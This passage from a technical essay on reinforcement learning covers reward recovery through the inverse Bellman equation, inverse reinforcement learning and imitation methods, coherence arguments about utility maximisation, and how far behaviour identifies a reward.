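In the second and third rows, exactly one reward fits whatever scores the evaluator supplies, so the scores still cannot fail the test, even though no free numbers are left. They can fail only if there are more equations than unknowns. When the reward is known, there are no unknowns, and each of the n equations for V is a real check. A Q-function could also fail if the reward could depend only on the state, because there would be nk equations for n unknowns.

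### Every Q-function passes too

A Q-function contains more numbers than V, so one might expect it to be easier to catch in a contradiction. But the optimality equation for Q can simply be solved for the reward:

R(s,a) = Q(s,a) − γE[maxₐ′ Q(s′,a′)]

This is the recovered reward. Any table of numbers can go on the right-hand side. If an evaluator scores the four actions at 7, 1, 4 and 3, the best scores are 7 at A and 4 at B, and the recovered rewards are

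stay: 7 − 0.9 × 7 = 0.7

go: 1 − 0.9 × 4 = −2.6

back: 4 − 0.9 × 7 = −2.3

finish: 3 − 0 = 3

Solving the MDP with these rewards gives 7, 1, 4 and 3. No other reward for each state and action would do so, because the Bellman equation determines each reward from Q. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues prove this uniqueness in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2023). If the reward may also depend on the next state, Q determines only its average over the possible next states.

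The recovered reward restates Q in another form. Each consists of four numbers, and either set can be computed from the other. The reward's uniqueness may make this result seem stronger than the one for V, but the calculation doesn't test whether anyone, including the evaluator, has that objective. If a bug changed the score for going from 1 to 6, the recovered reward would change to match, and the new table would pass the consistency check just as the old one did.

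### Why Q settles the choice of action and V does not

Q and V differ in what they imply about behaviour. Each of the three rewards for the scores 5 and 2 has its own optimal Q-function.

| Reward | Q(A, stay) | Q(A, go) | Q(B, back) | Q(B, finish) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shaped zero reward | 5 | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| Shaped real task | 4.1 | 5 | 0.1 | 2 |
| State-only reward | 5 | 2.3 | 2 | −2.5 |

In every row the higher number at A is 5 and the higher number at B is 2. V̂ keeps only these maxima, not which action attains them. A greedy agent that has Q can pick the action with the highest entry at its current state. It doesn't need the reward or the dynamics, because Q already accounts for both.

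An agent that has only V̂ must compute R(s,a) + γE[V̂(s′)] for each action, which requires the dynamics and the immediate reward. At A, staying leads to a discounted score of 4.5 and going leads to 1.8, so going is better only if its immediate reward is more than 2.7 above that of staying. At B, finishing is better only if its reward is more than 4.5 above that of going back. The scores contribute only these two thresholds to the decision. Under the shaped zero reward, the reward differences equal the thresholds, so the agent is indifferent. Under the shaped real task they are 3.6 and 6.4, and under the state-only reward they are both zero.

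The choice of reward determines whether an evaluator's scores are right. If the evaluator scores only states, the reward also determines which behaviour those scores recommend. Action scores determine the behaviour by themselves, because every reward for which a given Q is optimal has the same optimal actions, namely the ones with the highest Q in each state.

### The same algebra as a method

In imitation learning, a program learns to reproduce an expert's behaviour from recorded examples, without access to the expert's reward. In inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), the goal is to infer a reward that would explain the behaviour. Researchers in both fields have used the backwards calculation for more than a decade, usually calling it the inverse Bellman equation or operator. The fact that a reward always exists is useful to them because the method can then always return one.

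A program can treat imitation as classification, with the expert's action as the label for each state. Many classifiers learn a score for every label and choose the highest, which *Around Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Score-based Classification* describes as "curiously reminiscent" of a Q-function and its greedy policy. Klein, Piot and colleagues (2013) built an algorithm on this resemblance in *A cascaded supervised learning approach to inverse reinforcement learning*. They first train a classifier on the expert's choices, then apply the inverse Bellman equation to its scores and fit a reward function to the results by regression.

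Suppose the expert in the example goes to B and finishes, and a classifier scores the expert's action at 1 and the other action at 0 in both states. The recovered rewards are −0.9 for staying, 0.1 for going, −0.9 for going back and 1 for finishing. The expert's policy is optimal for this reward, although the classifier's scores took no account of the future and the real reward was 10 for finishing and 0 for everything else. Klein and colleagues prove that, in general, the expert is near-optimal for the reward their method computes. Previous methods often had to solve an MDP for each candidate reward, but this one does not. It compared well with other methods on a simulated highway and on the mountain car problem, where a weak car must rock back and forth to climb a hill, though it needed some heuristics when it had only the expert's data.

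Piot, Geist and Pietquin (2014), in *Boosted and Reward-regularized Classification for Apprenticeship Learning*, observed that any score function has a recovered reward and added a demand of their own: the reward should be sparse, meaning zero on most steps. Their algorithm chooses scores q that separate the expert's actions from the others by a margin, and it penalises the average of

|q(s,a) − γ maxₐ′ q(s′,a′)|

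over recorded steps. The classifier's scores of 0 and 1 imply rewards whose sizes add up to 2.9. Dividing the true Q* by 10 gives scores of 0.81, 0.9, 0.81 and 1, which recommend the same actions but imply a reward of 1 for finishing and 0 for everything else. The penalty favours this second table and the margin favours the first, so the result depends on the weight that the designer gives to each. The preference for a sparse reward comes from an assumption about the task, and the Bellman equation would accept either table.

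In a later paper, *Bridging the Gap Between Imitation Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the same three researchers show that the operator gives a one-to-one correspondence between solutions to the imitation problem and solutions to the reward problem.

*Deep Inverse Q-learning with Constraints* (2020) assumes that the expert follows the Boltzmann rule, under which ratios of action probabilities determine differences between Q-values. It then solves for the immediate reward in closed form and concludes that the method can recover the true reward from such an expert's data. That conclusion needs a further assumption, because an expert with a shaped version of the reward would behave identically. Without that assumption, the method can recover a reward that explains the data, but not necessarily the true one.

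*IQ-Learn* (Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2021) used the operator to avoid training a policy for each candidate reward. Many earlier methods did this in an inner loop while searching for a reward in an outer loop, which often made learning unstable. IQ-Learn works with the soft Bellman equation, in which log Σ exp Q(s,a) replaces the maximum over actions. For a fixed policy, each reward corresponds to exactly one soft Q-function, so the program can search over Q instead of over rewards. The best policy for a given Q has an explicit formula, with probabilities proportional to exp Q(s,a), so no inner loop is needed. The program adjusts Q to make the implied reward, Q(s,a) − γE[V(s′)], high on the expert's steps while keeping the value of the starting states low and penalising large rewards.

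From a single demonstration, IQ-Learn scored 3,546 on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, where the expert scored 3,533. On a simulated humanoid it scored 5,227 against the expert's 5,313, while GAIL, a well-known earlier method with two competing networks, scored 233. On Hopper, the recovered rewards had a correlation of 0.99 with the true ones. This is compatible with the freedom to choose V, because the penalty on large rewards selects one Q-function from the many that would produce the same behaviour. The correlation is evidence that the penalty suited Hopper, but it does not show that the expert's behaviour determined the reward.

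Garg and colleagues note that their recovered rewards depend on the dynamics, so one cannot simply reuse them in another environment. The reward from the 0-and-1 classifier shows the problem. Suppose someone swaps the controls at A, so that "stay" leads to B and "go" leaves the agent at A. Under the real reward, the agent should choose "stay" and then finish. Under the recovered reward, the agent never leaves A, because choosing "go" forever earns 0.1 per step, a discounted total of 1, while choosing "stay" and then finishing earns −0.9 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.

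The operator is still in use. *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching* (2026) estimates Q and V first, then computes Q(s,a) − γV(s′) for each recorded step and trains a network to predict the result. The paper describes this last stage as "enforcing Bellman consistency". Because this stage defines the reward as whatever makes Q and V consistent, their consistency is not evidence that the estimates are correct. *Generalist Reward Models* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) applies the soft version of the operator to the output scores of language models.

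*Inverse Preference Learning* (2023) combines the operator with outside information about the reward. Preference-based learning usually trains one model to predict the reward behind people's choices between pairs of recorded behaviours, and another to act on that reward. This method instead writes the reward as (I − γP^π)Q and fits Q directly to the comparisons, so it needs no separate reward model. A Q-function can fit the comparisons badly, because the reward it implies may rank two behaviours in the opposite order from the people who compared them.

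## Is this the same as saying that every behaviour maximises some utility?

The two claims are different, though people often make them for similar reasons. The older argument constructs a utility function that a system's behaviour maximises, whereas the result for values constructs a reward under which an evaluator's values are correct. Both constructions always succeed, and a single reward can make both the behaviour optimal and the values correct.

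### Utility for whatever happened

For any system, we can define a utility function that assigns 1 to its complete history, including every situation it met and everything it did, and 0 to every other possible history. Nothing the system could have done would have scored higher, so its behaviour maximised this function. In this sense a rock maximises utility, because we can assign 1 to the history in which it lies still.

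This function covers only one history. If a chance event leads to a different one, every action from then on is worth 0. Another version covers all situations by giving a reward of 1 to the action the system's policy takes in each one, and 0 to every other action. The system then receives the maximum reward, 1, at every step.

The second version needs a correction if the process can end. Suppose an agent in the A-B-T example goes from A to B and then finishes, and we give each of those two actions a reward of 1 and all others 0. With γ = 0.9, its policy earns 1 + 0.9 = 1.9 from A. An agent that instead goes back and forth between A and B forever earns 1 + 0.81 + 0.81² + …, or about 5.3, even though going back earns nothing. Finishing gives up all later rewards, so this reward favours a different policy from the one we meant it to explain. We can avoid this by giving 0 to the policy's own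 actions and −1 to the others. The policy then earns 0 in total, and any departure from it makes the total negative.

In a discussion on the forum LessWrong, *if it looks like utility maximizer and quacks like utility*, one participant asks whether all behaviour can be described as maximising some function. Another agrees and says this is why "it's important that the function be specified beforehand". Daniel Dewey, who works on the theory of AI agents, used the construction to show that any agent can be written as a utility maximiser.

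*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), which proposes training AI systems with rewards learned from human feedback, uses a similar construction to show that a suitable reward exists. The agent is rewarded every few steps if and only if its history so far belongs to the set of all histories in which it behaves as its user intends. The paper adds that, in practice, a model might be unable to represent this reward or learn it from a reasonable amount of data.

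### The debate over coherence arguments

The best-known use of the argument is in a debate about advanced AI. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that if an agent's preferences between gambles satisfy a few conditions, its choices maximise the expected value of some utility function. Agents that violate such conditions can lose out by their own standards. For example, suppose someone prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries and cherries to apples, and will pay a penny for each improvement. If they have an apple, they will pay to swap it for a cherry, the cherry for a banana and the banana for an apple, and end up with the same fruit and three fewer pennies.

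Some researchers inferred from results like this that a sufficiently capable AI would maximise expected utility, and would therefore pursue goals, perhaps dangerous ones. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected to the second step in a 2018 essay. A reply on LessWrong, *comment on coherence arguments do not imply goal directed*, reduces his objection to two premises, that any behaviour maximises some utility function and that not all behaviour is goal-directed. It follows that maximising some utility function does not make a system goal-directed. Shah left open whether AI systems will have goals, but concluded that an argument that they will needs a further premise, such as one about what people will choose to build.

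The reply calls Shah's argument technically sound but says it misses an important connection between coherence and goal-directed behaviour. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* agrees with Shah that coherence is consistent with any history of behaviour. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, disputes Shah's wider conclusion and argues that coherence arguments still give a reason to expect more goal-directed behaviour, which Grace defines as "consistently doing whatever makes certain favored outcomes more likely".

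### Fitting the scores and the behaviour together

Shah's argument concerns an agent's actions, but an agent may also have a value function that we can inspect. We might hope to find a contradiction between the two, for example if the agent assigns a high value to its current state and then moves to one with a low value.

For state values, this never works, because subtracting penalties from the shaped zero reward can make any chosen actions optimal while the scores stay right. For any scores V̂, with zero at terminal states, and any deterministic policy π, let the penalty d(s,a) be zero for the action that π takes in s and positive for every other action. The reward is then

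R(s,a) = V̂(s) − γE[V̂(s′)] − d(s,a)

To check that V̂ satisfies the optimality equation, add the discounted value of the next state to this reward:

R(s,a) + γE[V̂(s′)] = V̂(s) − d(s,a)

The right-hand side reaches its maximum, V̂(s), only for the action that π takes. With γ below 1, V̂ is therefore the optimal value function and π is the only optimal policy.

Suppose the scores are 5 for A and 2 for B, the agent stays at A and goes back from B, and every other action has a penalty of 1. The rewards are

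stay: 5 − 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 0.5

go: 5 − 0.9 × 2 − 1 = 2.2

back: 2 − 0.9 × 5 − 0 = −2.5

finish: 2 − 0 − 1 = 1

From A, staying is worth 0.5 + 4.5 = 5 and going is worth 2.2 + 1.8 = 4. From B, going back is worth −2.5 + 4.5 = 2 and finishing is worth 1. The scores are right and the agent is acting optimally, even though going and finishing have the higher immediate rewards.

The opposite policy works equally well with the same scores.

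| Action | Reward if the agent stays and goes back | Reward if the agent goes and finishes |
|---|---|---|
| stay | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| go | 2.2 | 3.2 |
| back | −2.5 | −3.5 |
| finish | 1 | 2 |

Under the rewards in the last column, an agent that scores A at 5 and B at 2 can leave A for B without acting against its own evaluations. The move gives a reward of 3.2 immediately, and B is worth another 1.8 after discounting, which adds up to A's score of 5.

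The older argument is a special case of this construction. If every score is zero, the reward is −d, which is 0 for the system's own actions and negative for all others. So if behaviour alone can always be rationalised, adding a table of state values should make no difference.

Adding a table of action values to the behaviour can rule out every reward. Suppose an evaluator scores staying at 7 and going at 1, and the agent goes. A Q-function determines only one reward for each state and action, and going is not optimal under that reward. No reward therefore makes both the scores correct and the choice optimal. This is a conflict if we assume that the agent always takes an optimal action, but not if we don't know how it plans.

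### Sets and rankings that no reward fits

So far, we have explained behaviour given as a single policy. The constructions can fail when we also specify which other policies would be equally good and which would be worse.

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) imagine a designer who uses a reward to tell a learning agent what to do. The task can be a set of acceptable policies, a partial ranking of policies, or a partial ranking of trajectories, which are sequences of states and actions. A reward captures a set of policies if all of them earn the highest possible total from the starting state and every other policy earns less. The reward must be Markov, meaning it can depend only on the current state, the action and the next state. The researchers prove that each kind of task includes cases that no Markov reward captures.

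One of their examples has two states, left and right, and two actions, 1 and 2. The agent starts on the left, and either action moves it to the other state. Alice wants the agent to take a different action in each state, but does not care which action goes where. The acceptable policies are (1,2) and (2,1), where the first number is the action on the left and the second is the action on the right. The unacceptable ones are (1,1) and (2,2).

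Write L₁ and L₂ for the rewards of the two actions on the left, and R₁ and R₂ for those on the right. The agent alternates between the states, so a policy (i,j) earns

V(i,j) = (Lᵢ + γRⱼ)/(1 − γ²)

and therefore

V(1,2) + V(2,1) = V(1,1) + V(2,2)

because each side contains all four rewards once. The acceptable policies can't both earn more than the unacceptable ones if the two pairs have the same sum. If γ = 0.9 and Alice pays 1 for action 1 on the left and action 2 on the right, (1,2) earns 10 but (2,1) earns nothing, less than either unacceptable policy. If she makes both acceptable policies optimal, the other two become optimal as well.

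*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* adds in its appendix that no choice of dynamics or discount factor lets a reward make only the two acceptable policies optimal. If both acceptable policies reach the right-hand state, then both actions must be optimal in both states, so all four policies are optimal. If one of them never reaches that state, changing its action there produces an unacceptable policy with the same total reward.

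A more familiar example is "always move in the same direction" on a grid. The acceptable policies are always left, always right, always up and always down. If always left and always up are both optimal, then so is moving left in some cells and up in others.

Some tasks become possible under a looser standard, which requires every acceptable policy to beat all the unacceptable ones but lets the acceptable policies earn different amounts. Suppose Alice accepts every policy in the two-state example except (2,2). If the three acceptable policies must tie, then by the equation above (2,2) ties with them too. Under the looser standard, she can give a reward of 1 for action 1 in either state, so that (1,1) earns 10, (1,2) earns about 5.3, (2,1) earns about 4.7 and (2,2) earns nothing. The looser standard does not help with the original task, because the sums must still be equal.

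Such failures are common. Abel and colleagues tested 200 random sets of acceptable policies per setting in small environments, usually with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some sets had no matching reward, and the share without one grew as the acceptable policies became less alike. They tested each set with a linear program that compares the acceptable policies with every policy that differs from one of them in a single state. The program runs in polynomial time and either finds a suitable reward or shows that none exists. They also prove that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments but none that works in all of them.

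None of this contradicts the older argument. The joint construction makes any one deterministic policy optimal and every other policy worse in at least one state. If the states where two policies differ are never reached, comparing their values only at the starting state can't tell them apart. Watching a single agent shows us one policy, but not which alternatives the agent would find equally acceptable. If we asked it to rank the alternatives, its answers might not fit any Markov reward.

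### Adding memory to the reward

The older argument in its original form is not subject to these limits because its utility depends on the whole history. We can assign a utility of 1 to each good trajectory and 0 to each bad one, however the trajectories are related.

A little memory is enough in the two-state example. If the state on the right also records which action the agent took on the left, Alice can give a reward of 1 for choosing the other action and 0 for repeating it. Both acceptable policies then earn 0.9/(1 − 0.81), or about 4.7, and the unacceptable ones earn 0. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) reports that a simple procedure for constructing states resolves the counterexample.

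*On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) compares many ways of stating an objective and finds that three others can express the same ranking. The first is a reward machine, which changes the reward depending on past events. The second, outer nonlinear Markov reward, applies a nonlinear function to a policy's expected total reward. The third is linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements such as "the agent eventually reaches A". In a deterministic environment, though, this logic can only sort deterministic policies into two classes, so it can't put three of them in strict order, which an ordinary reward can often do.

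Another approach is to use several Markov rewards together. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that for any set of deterministic policies, some combination of Markov rewards characterises that set. The paper suggests that such sets can violate von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence condition, which requires that mixing each of two options with the same third option not change their ranking. In the two-state example, the better action in the left state depends on what the agent does in the right state.

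The result of the Bellman test therefore depends on the choice of states as well as the choice of reward. An evaluator that gives the right-hand state a single score cannot record that the state's prospects depend on what the agent did before. Splitting the state allows two scores, but it also gives anyone constructing a reward more numbers to choose.

### When attributing a utility is informative

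A common reply to the older argument is that a utility function explains behaviour only if it is simpler than the behaviour. For an agent that always heads for one cell of a 100 × 100 grid, listing one of four moves for each of the 10,000 cells takes 20,000 bits. The reward constructed from the agent's policy takes the same number, because it contains the same list. But a reward for reaching the goal takes only about 14 bits to specify the goal cell, and anyone with a map can then work out a route from every other cell.

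We can also use the short description to predict behaviour. If someone builds a wall across the usual route, the reward for reaching the goal implies that the agent will go round it, whereas the reward copied from the agent's old policy implies that it will keep pushing against the wall. Assigning a utility of 1 to the history that actually happened and 0 to all others gives no prediction, because every history with the new wall has a utility of 0.

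Requiring a simple utility function doesn't exclude the rock, because "lying still is worth 1" is short and correctly predicts that the rock will lie still tomorrow. But "it lies still" is at least as short and makes the same prediction, so the utility adds nothing. The useful comparison is between the utility function and the best description of the behaviour that doesn't mention utility.

The same comparison applies to an evaluator. In the A-B-T example, the scores 8.1, 9, 8.1 and 10 for the four actions give recovered rewards of 0, 0, 0 and 10. The arbitrary scores 7, 1, 4 and 3 give recovered rewards of 0.7, −2.6, −2.3 and 3. Each set is Bellman-consistent with its recovered rewards. But arbitrary scores would rarely produce three zeros, so the first set is some evidence that the evaluator is tracking a reward for finishing.

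How simple a reward looks depends on the language used to describe it. A language with a word for "goal cell", for example, makes some objectives shorter to describe. This matters less when there is a lot of behaviour to explain, because translating between two languages adds only a fixed number of bits. With four rewards, the choice of language could determine the answer.

Others reply that coherence theorems concern preferences over outcomes that someone has specified, such as how much fruit and money a person has, rather than over arbitrary histories. The trader's customer ends up worse off by that measure, even if they enjoyed the trades. If we also require the utility to depend only on the final state, much of the freedom to rationalise behaviour disappears.

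People often care about more than where they end up. The version of Grace's essay that AI Impacts shared describes an airline boasting that it exploited a passenger. The passenger paid to leave home and come back, but is no worse off, because they wanted the trip. An agent that seems to twitch pointlessly could likewise care about "whole delicate histories and relationships". We can't tell from its choices alone that it is making a mistake, because it makes each trade at a different time and may count the same fruit at two times as different outcomes.

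Shah's defenders can therefore answer that the conclusion depends on the specification. If we assume that an agent cares only about fruit and money, circular trades are a mistake, but that assumption doesn't come from the theorem and needs separate support. For an AI system, the fact that its developers trained it on the results of its actions might be good evidence. The LessWrong participant who wanted the function specified beforehand allowed "logical criteria" for deciding which functions count as an alternative. The Bellman test likewise needs either a reward stated before anyone looks at the scores or a rule that excludes some rewards in advance.

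## How much of the reward can be learned from behaviour?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) aims to infer an agent's reward from its behaviour. In the simplest case, the observer knows the dynamics, the discount factor and the agent's whole policy, but not its reward. Even then, many rewards fit the behaviour equally well. How many depends on how the agent chooses its actions and whether the observer can see it act in more than one environment.

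### The rewards that make a policy optimal

Ng and Russell, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), described the set of all rewards for which an observed policy is optimal. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate the condition for rewards that depend only on the state in which the agent arrives:

(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every action a

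Here R lists the reward of each state, P_π holds the transition probabilities under the policy, and P_a holds those for taking action a in every state. The product (I − γP_π)⁻¹R gives the value of each state under the policy. Multiplying it by P_π gives the expected value of the next state if the agent takes the policy's action, and multiplying it by P_a gives the expected value if the agent takes action a instead and then returns to the policy. The condition therefore requires that no single departure from the policy, in any state, increases this expected value. The policy is then optimal because its values satisfy the optimality equation, which has only one solution.

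Suppose we see an agent in the A-B-T example go from A to B and finish. Let x, y and z be its rewards for arriving at A, B and T. Arriving at T is worth z, arriving at B is worth y + 0.9z, and arriving at A is worth x + 0.9y + 0.81z. Going must be at least as good as staying, and finishing at least as good as going back:

y + 0.9z ≥ x + 0.9y + 0.81z

z ≥ x + 0.9y + 0.81z

The real task, with x = y = 0 and z = 10, satisfies both inequalities. They still hold if the agent also receives a bonus of up to about 2.11 for each arrival at B, the largest flat bonus that leaves the best policy unchanged. They also hold if x = −1 and y = z = 0. So the agent's reward could be for finishing, for both finishing and visiting B, or it could consist only of a penalty for A.

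The inequalities always hold when all three rewards are zero, since both sides are then zero. An agent with this reward is indifferent between all policies, so anything it does is optimal. Amin and Singh point out that more experiments cannot rule out a zero reward, because an indifferent agent may happen to act like an agent with any other reward. So an algorithm that always recognised indifferent agents would misjudge some agents that do have preferences. Amin and Singh therefore define success only for agents whose reward is not constant.

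Skalse and colleagues exclude the zero reward by assuming that the agent takes every optimal action with nonzero probability. If such an agent never stays at A, staying must be worse than going. This is a strong assumption, since an agent with two equally good actions could always take the same one.

An IRL algorithm needs a rule for choosing one of the rewards that fit the observed behaviour. The rule that Amin and Singh attribute to Ng and Russell favours a large gap in value between the observed action and the next best one, and penalises large rewards. The rule always produces an answer, but the designer supplies the preference for that answer.

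### What different kinds of data can fix

Skalse and colleagues worked out how much about the reward remains unknown even with unlimited data. They group all the rewards that would produce the same data, because more data of that kind can't distinguish them. Whether this ambiguity matters depends on how the reward will be used. If every reward in a group has the same optimal policies in an environment, an engineer who only wants an optimal policy for that environment can use any of them.

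Among the objects that describe an agent's values or choices, a Q-function narrows down the possible rewards the most. It leaves unknown only how each expected reward is divided among the next states. For example, if a move succeeds 80% of the time, a reward of 5 for success and −20 for failure averages to zero, so the Q-function is the same as if the move never earned anything.

An observer usually sees choices rather than Q-values. These are most informative if the agent is softly optimal, meaning that it takes better actions more often but sometimes takes worse ones. Suppose it follows the Boltzmann rule, choosing actions with probability proportional to exp(βQ*(s,a)), where β measures how strongly it favours better actions. With β = 1 and the real reward, it leaves A 71% of the time and finishes from B 87% of the time. The observer can recover the differences in Q* by dividing the log-odds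 by β, which gives 0.9 at A and 1.9 at B. These differences determine the advantages, which are −0.9 for staying at A, −1.9 for going back from B and 0 for the best action in each state.

The odds don't reveal the overall level of Q* in a state, because adding the same number to both actions' Q-values, as shaping does, leaves the odds unchanged. Skalse and colleagues prove that a softly optimal policy determines the expected rewards up to potential-based shaping but no further. The result also holds for an agent that maximises reward plus a bonus for unpredictability. Adamczyk, Arriojas and colleagues (2022) state the shaping theorem for such agents in both directions in *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*. The converse is stronger here than for optimal agents. Ng, Harada and Russell had to let the dynamics vary to show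 that other bonuses can change which policies are optimal, but with a softly optimal agent any other change in expected reward alters the choice probabilities even in a single known environment.

The observer must also know β, since doubling every reward and halving β produces the same choices.

Choosing a shaping potential amounts to choosing the agent's values, as in the theorem of Cao and colleagues. If the observer sets every value to zero, the reward becomes λ log π(a|s), where λ is the size of the bonus for unpredictability. Under this reward, the agent can behave as observed without looking ahead, because every later state has a value of zero. Cao and colleagues note that many IRL methods tacitly assume something close to this.

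An optimal policy determines much less about the reward than a softly optimal one, because it shows which actions are best but not by how much. Skalse and colleagues prove that the rewards with a given set of optimal policies are exactly those we can build, as before, from any state values and any positive penalties for the suboptimal actions.

| Known to the observer | What it fixes in the A-B-T example | Numbers left free |
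|---|---|---|
| Q-function | All four expected rewards | None |
| Softly optimal policy, with β | Advantages of −0.9 and −1.9 | Two potentials |
| Set of optimal policies | That both advantages are negative | Two potentials and two penalties |

These results assume that the observer knows what the agent would do in every state. An observer who sees only the paths an optimal agent takes may not learn what it would do in states it never visits. For example, an optimal agent that starts at B finishes at once, so the observer never sees what it would do at A. The rewards at A could then be almost anything, as long as they don't make it worthwhile to go back to A.

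### Asking for preferences

We can ask the agent to rank lotteries over whole trajectories instead of watching what it does. One such lottery gives an even chance of finishing at once or going round a loop first. If the agent's preferences satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions, they determine each trajectory's discounted total reward up to a positive scale factor and a constant shared by all trajectories.

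Shaping subtracts Φ(s₀) from the total reward of every trajectory that starts at s₀. If Φ is the same at all starting states, every total shifts by the same constant, which preferences between lotteries over trajectories cannot reveal. If Φ differs between starting states, shaping changes how trajectories from different starts compare. Skalse and colleagues therefore find that these preferences determine the reward up to scale and shaping with equal potential at all starting states. The rewards of steps that the agent can never reach also remain unknown.

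Under the real task's reward, starting at B and finishing is worth 10, while starting at A, going and then finishing is worth 9. Under the shaped version, with rewards of −0.4, 3.2, −4.4 and 2, the same trajectories are worth 2 and 5 respectively. If the process can start in either state, the agent's preference between these trajectories distinguishes the two rewards. If it always starts at A, no comparison between possible trajectories can distinguish them, because shaping lowers every trajectory's total by 4.

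Comparisons of fragments can reveal even more. Suppose a person may compare a single step with no step at all, and makes mistakes according to a Boltzmann rule with a known β. The reward for the step is then

R = (1/β) log(p/(1 − p))

where p is the probability of choosing the step. With β = 0.1, a person whose reward for finishing is 10 chooses it over nothing 73% of the time, and the observer can calculate the 10 from that rate. Someone who never made mistakes would choose it every time, which would reveal only that the reward is positive. Skalse and colleagues warn that the precision depends heavily on the assumed pattern of mistakes.

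Most of these sources are good enough for an observer who only wants an optimal policy in the same environment. Error-free comparisons of fragments are an exception because they show how the fragments rank but not how much their rewards differ, and the best policy may depend on whether a possible gain is large enough to justify the risk of a loss.

### Assuming the payoff of one action

Economists encountered the same ambiguity in models of dynamic discrete choice, which describe repeated decisions such as a manager's choice each month whether to replace an engine. John Rust discussed it in a 1994 handbook chapter, and Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar gave a general treatment in 2002. Even an analyst who knows the discount factor and the distribution of the random influences on choice cannot recover the payoffs from the data without also assuming the payoff of one reference action in each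 state.

The A-B-T example shows why this is enough. A softly optimal agent's choices give the advantages, and every reward that fits them has the form

R(s,a) = advantage + v(s) − γE[v(s′)]

for some values v. If we assume that going and going back both pay nothing, we get two equations:

v(A) − 0.9v(B) = 0

−1.9 + v(B) − 0.9v(A) = 0

The solution is v(A) = 9 and v(B) = 10, and the remaining rewards are 0 for staying and 10 for finishing, as in the real task. In general, one known reward per state gives as many equations as there are states. The solution is unique because the matrix I − γP is invertible, which is also why a policy has only one value function.

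If we assume instead that going and finishing have zero reward, both values are zero and the four rewards are −0.9, 0, −1.9 and 0. The agent is now penalised for staying and going back rather than rewarded for finishing. The data fit both assumptions equally well, so the analyst needs some other reason to believe that a particular action has zero reward.

### Continuous states and actions

The results so far cover finite sets of states and actions, but a robot's position and speed vary continuously. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) extends the shaping result to very general state and action spaces, for softly optimal agents in tasks that last a fixed number of steps. It proves that adding a term to the reward leaves the distribution of the agent's trajectories unchanged exactly when the term is potential-based shaping, ignoring reward changes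 in situations that the agent encounters with probability zero. The potential may vary from step to step but must be zero after the last step.

They also give a test for whether a reward consists only of shaping: every action must have zero advantage under every policy. In our discounted example, the analogue is the shaped zero reward, under which all policies are equally good.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour study rewards that are weighted sums of known features. They show that the function an IRL algorithm minimises is flat in exactly those directions in which changing the weights does not affect behaviour. With n demonstrations, the squared error in the weights shrinks in proportion to 1/n if we weight it by the curvature of that function. This measure ignores error in the flat directions, which more demonstrations cannot reduce.

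### What happens when the environment changes

*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* distinguishes between using an inferred reward to imitate an agent and using it to understand a person's preferences. The reward need not match the agent's real aims if we only want to imitate it, but it should match a person's preferences as closely as possible if we want to understand them. We also need an accurate reward to predict how an agent will act in new conditions. For example, knowing how investors trade without a tax on trades is not enough to estimate how the tax would affect them.

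Suppose an observer infers the shaped version of the real task and stores it as a table of rewards, with −0.4 for staying, 3.2 for going, −4.4 for going back and 2 for finishing. In the original environment, the best policy under this table is also optimal for the real task. Now suppose that "go" stops working, so an agent that tries it from A remains at A. Under the table, the agent still earns 3.2 per attempt, so trying forever is worth 3.2/(1 − 0.9) = 32.

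| State | Action | Value under the real reward | Value under the inferred table |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | stay | 0 | −0.4 + 0.9 × 32 = 28.4 |
| A | go (fails) | 0 | 3.2 + 0.9 × 32 = 32 |
| B | back | 0 | −4.4 + 0.9 × 32 = 24.4 |
| B | finish | 10 | 2 |

At B, the agent should finish and collect the 10. With the inferred table, it goes back to A and tries the broken action forever.

The 3.2 is the shaping reward for moving from A, where the potential is 4, to B, where it is 8. The table still assigns this reward after the attempted move no longer reaches B. If the program had stored the potential and computed the shaping reward from the state actually reached, a failed attempt would earn 0.9 × 4 − 4 = −0.4, and the agent would correctly finish from B. The shaping theorem holds for any dynamics, but only if the shaping term is computed from the actual transitions.

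An observer in the original environment cannot learn what a failed attempt should earn, because attempts never fail there. Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this result. If the reward may depend on the next state, and a state and action have different transition probabilities in the original and new environments, then for any number we choose, some reward fits the original data perfectly and has that number as its expected value for that state and action in the new environment. This is true even if the data include the whole Q-function.

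Their proof requires only a small difference in the dynamics. Suppose "go" succeeded 90% of the time in the old environment and succeeds 80% of the time in the new one. A reward of −100 for success and 900 for failure averages to 0 in the old environment:

0.9 × (−100) + 0.1 × 900 = 0

In the new one it averages to 100:

0.8 × (−100) + 0.2 × 900 = 100

Such a reward is implausible, but the theorem sets no limit on the size of rewards. If rewards are at most 10 in size, the same calculation gives a gap of at most about 1.1. The theorem shows that the data alone provide no guarantee, but when the dynamics change only slightly, even a loose bound on the rewards restores much of that guarantee.

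The problem remains even if the reward can't depend on the next state. Rewards that depend on the state and action can still be shaped, and the broken "go" example shows that this shaping is enough to cause a failure.

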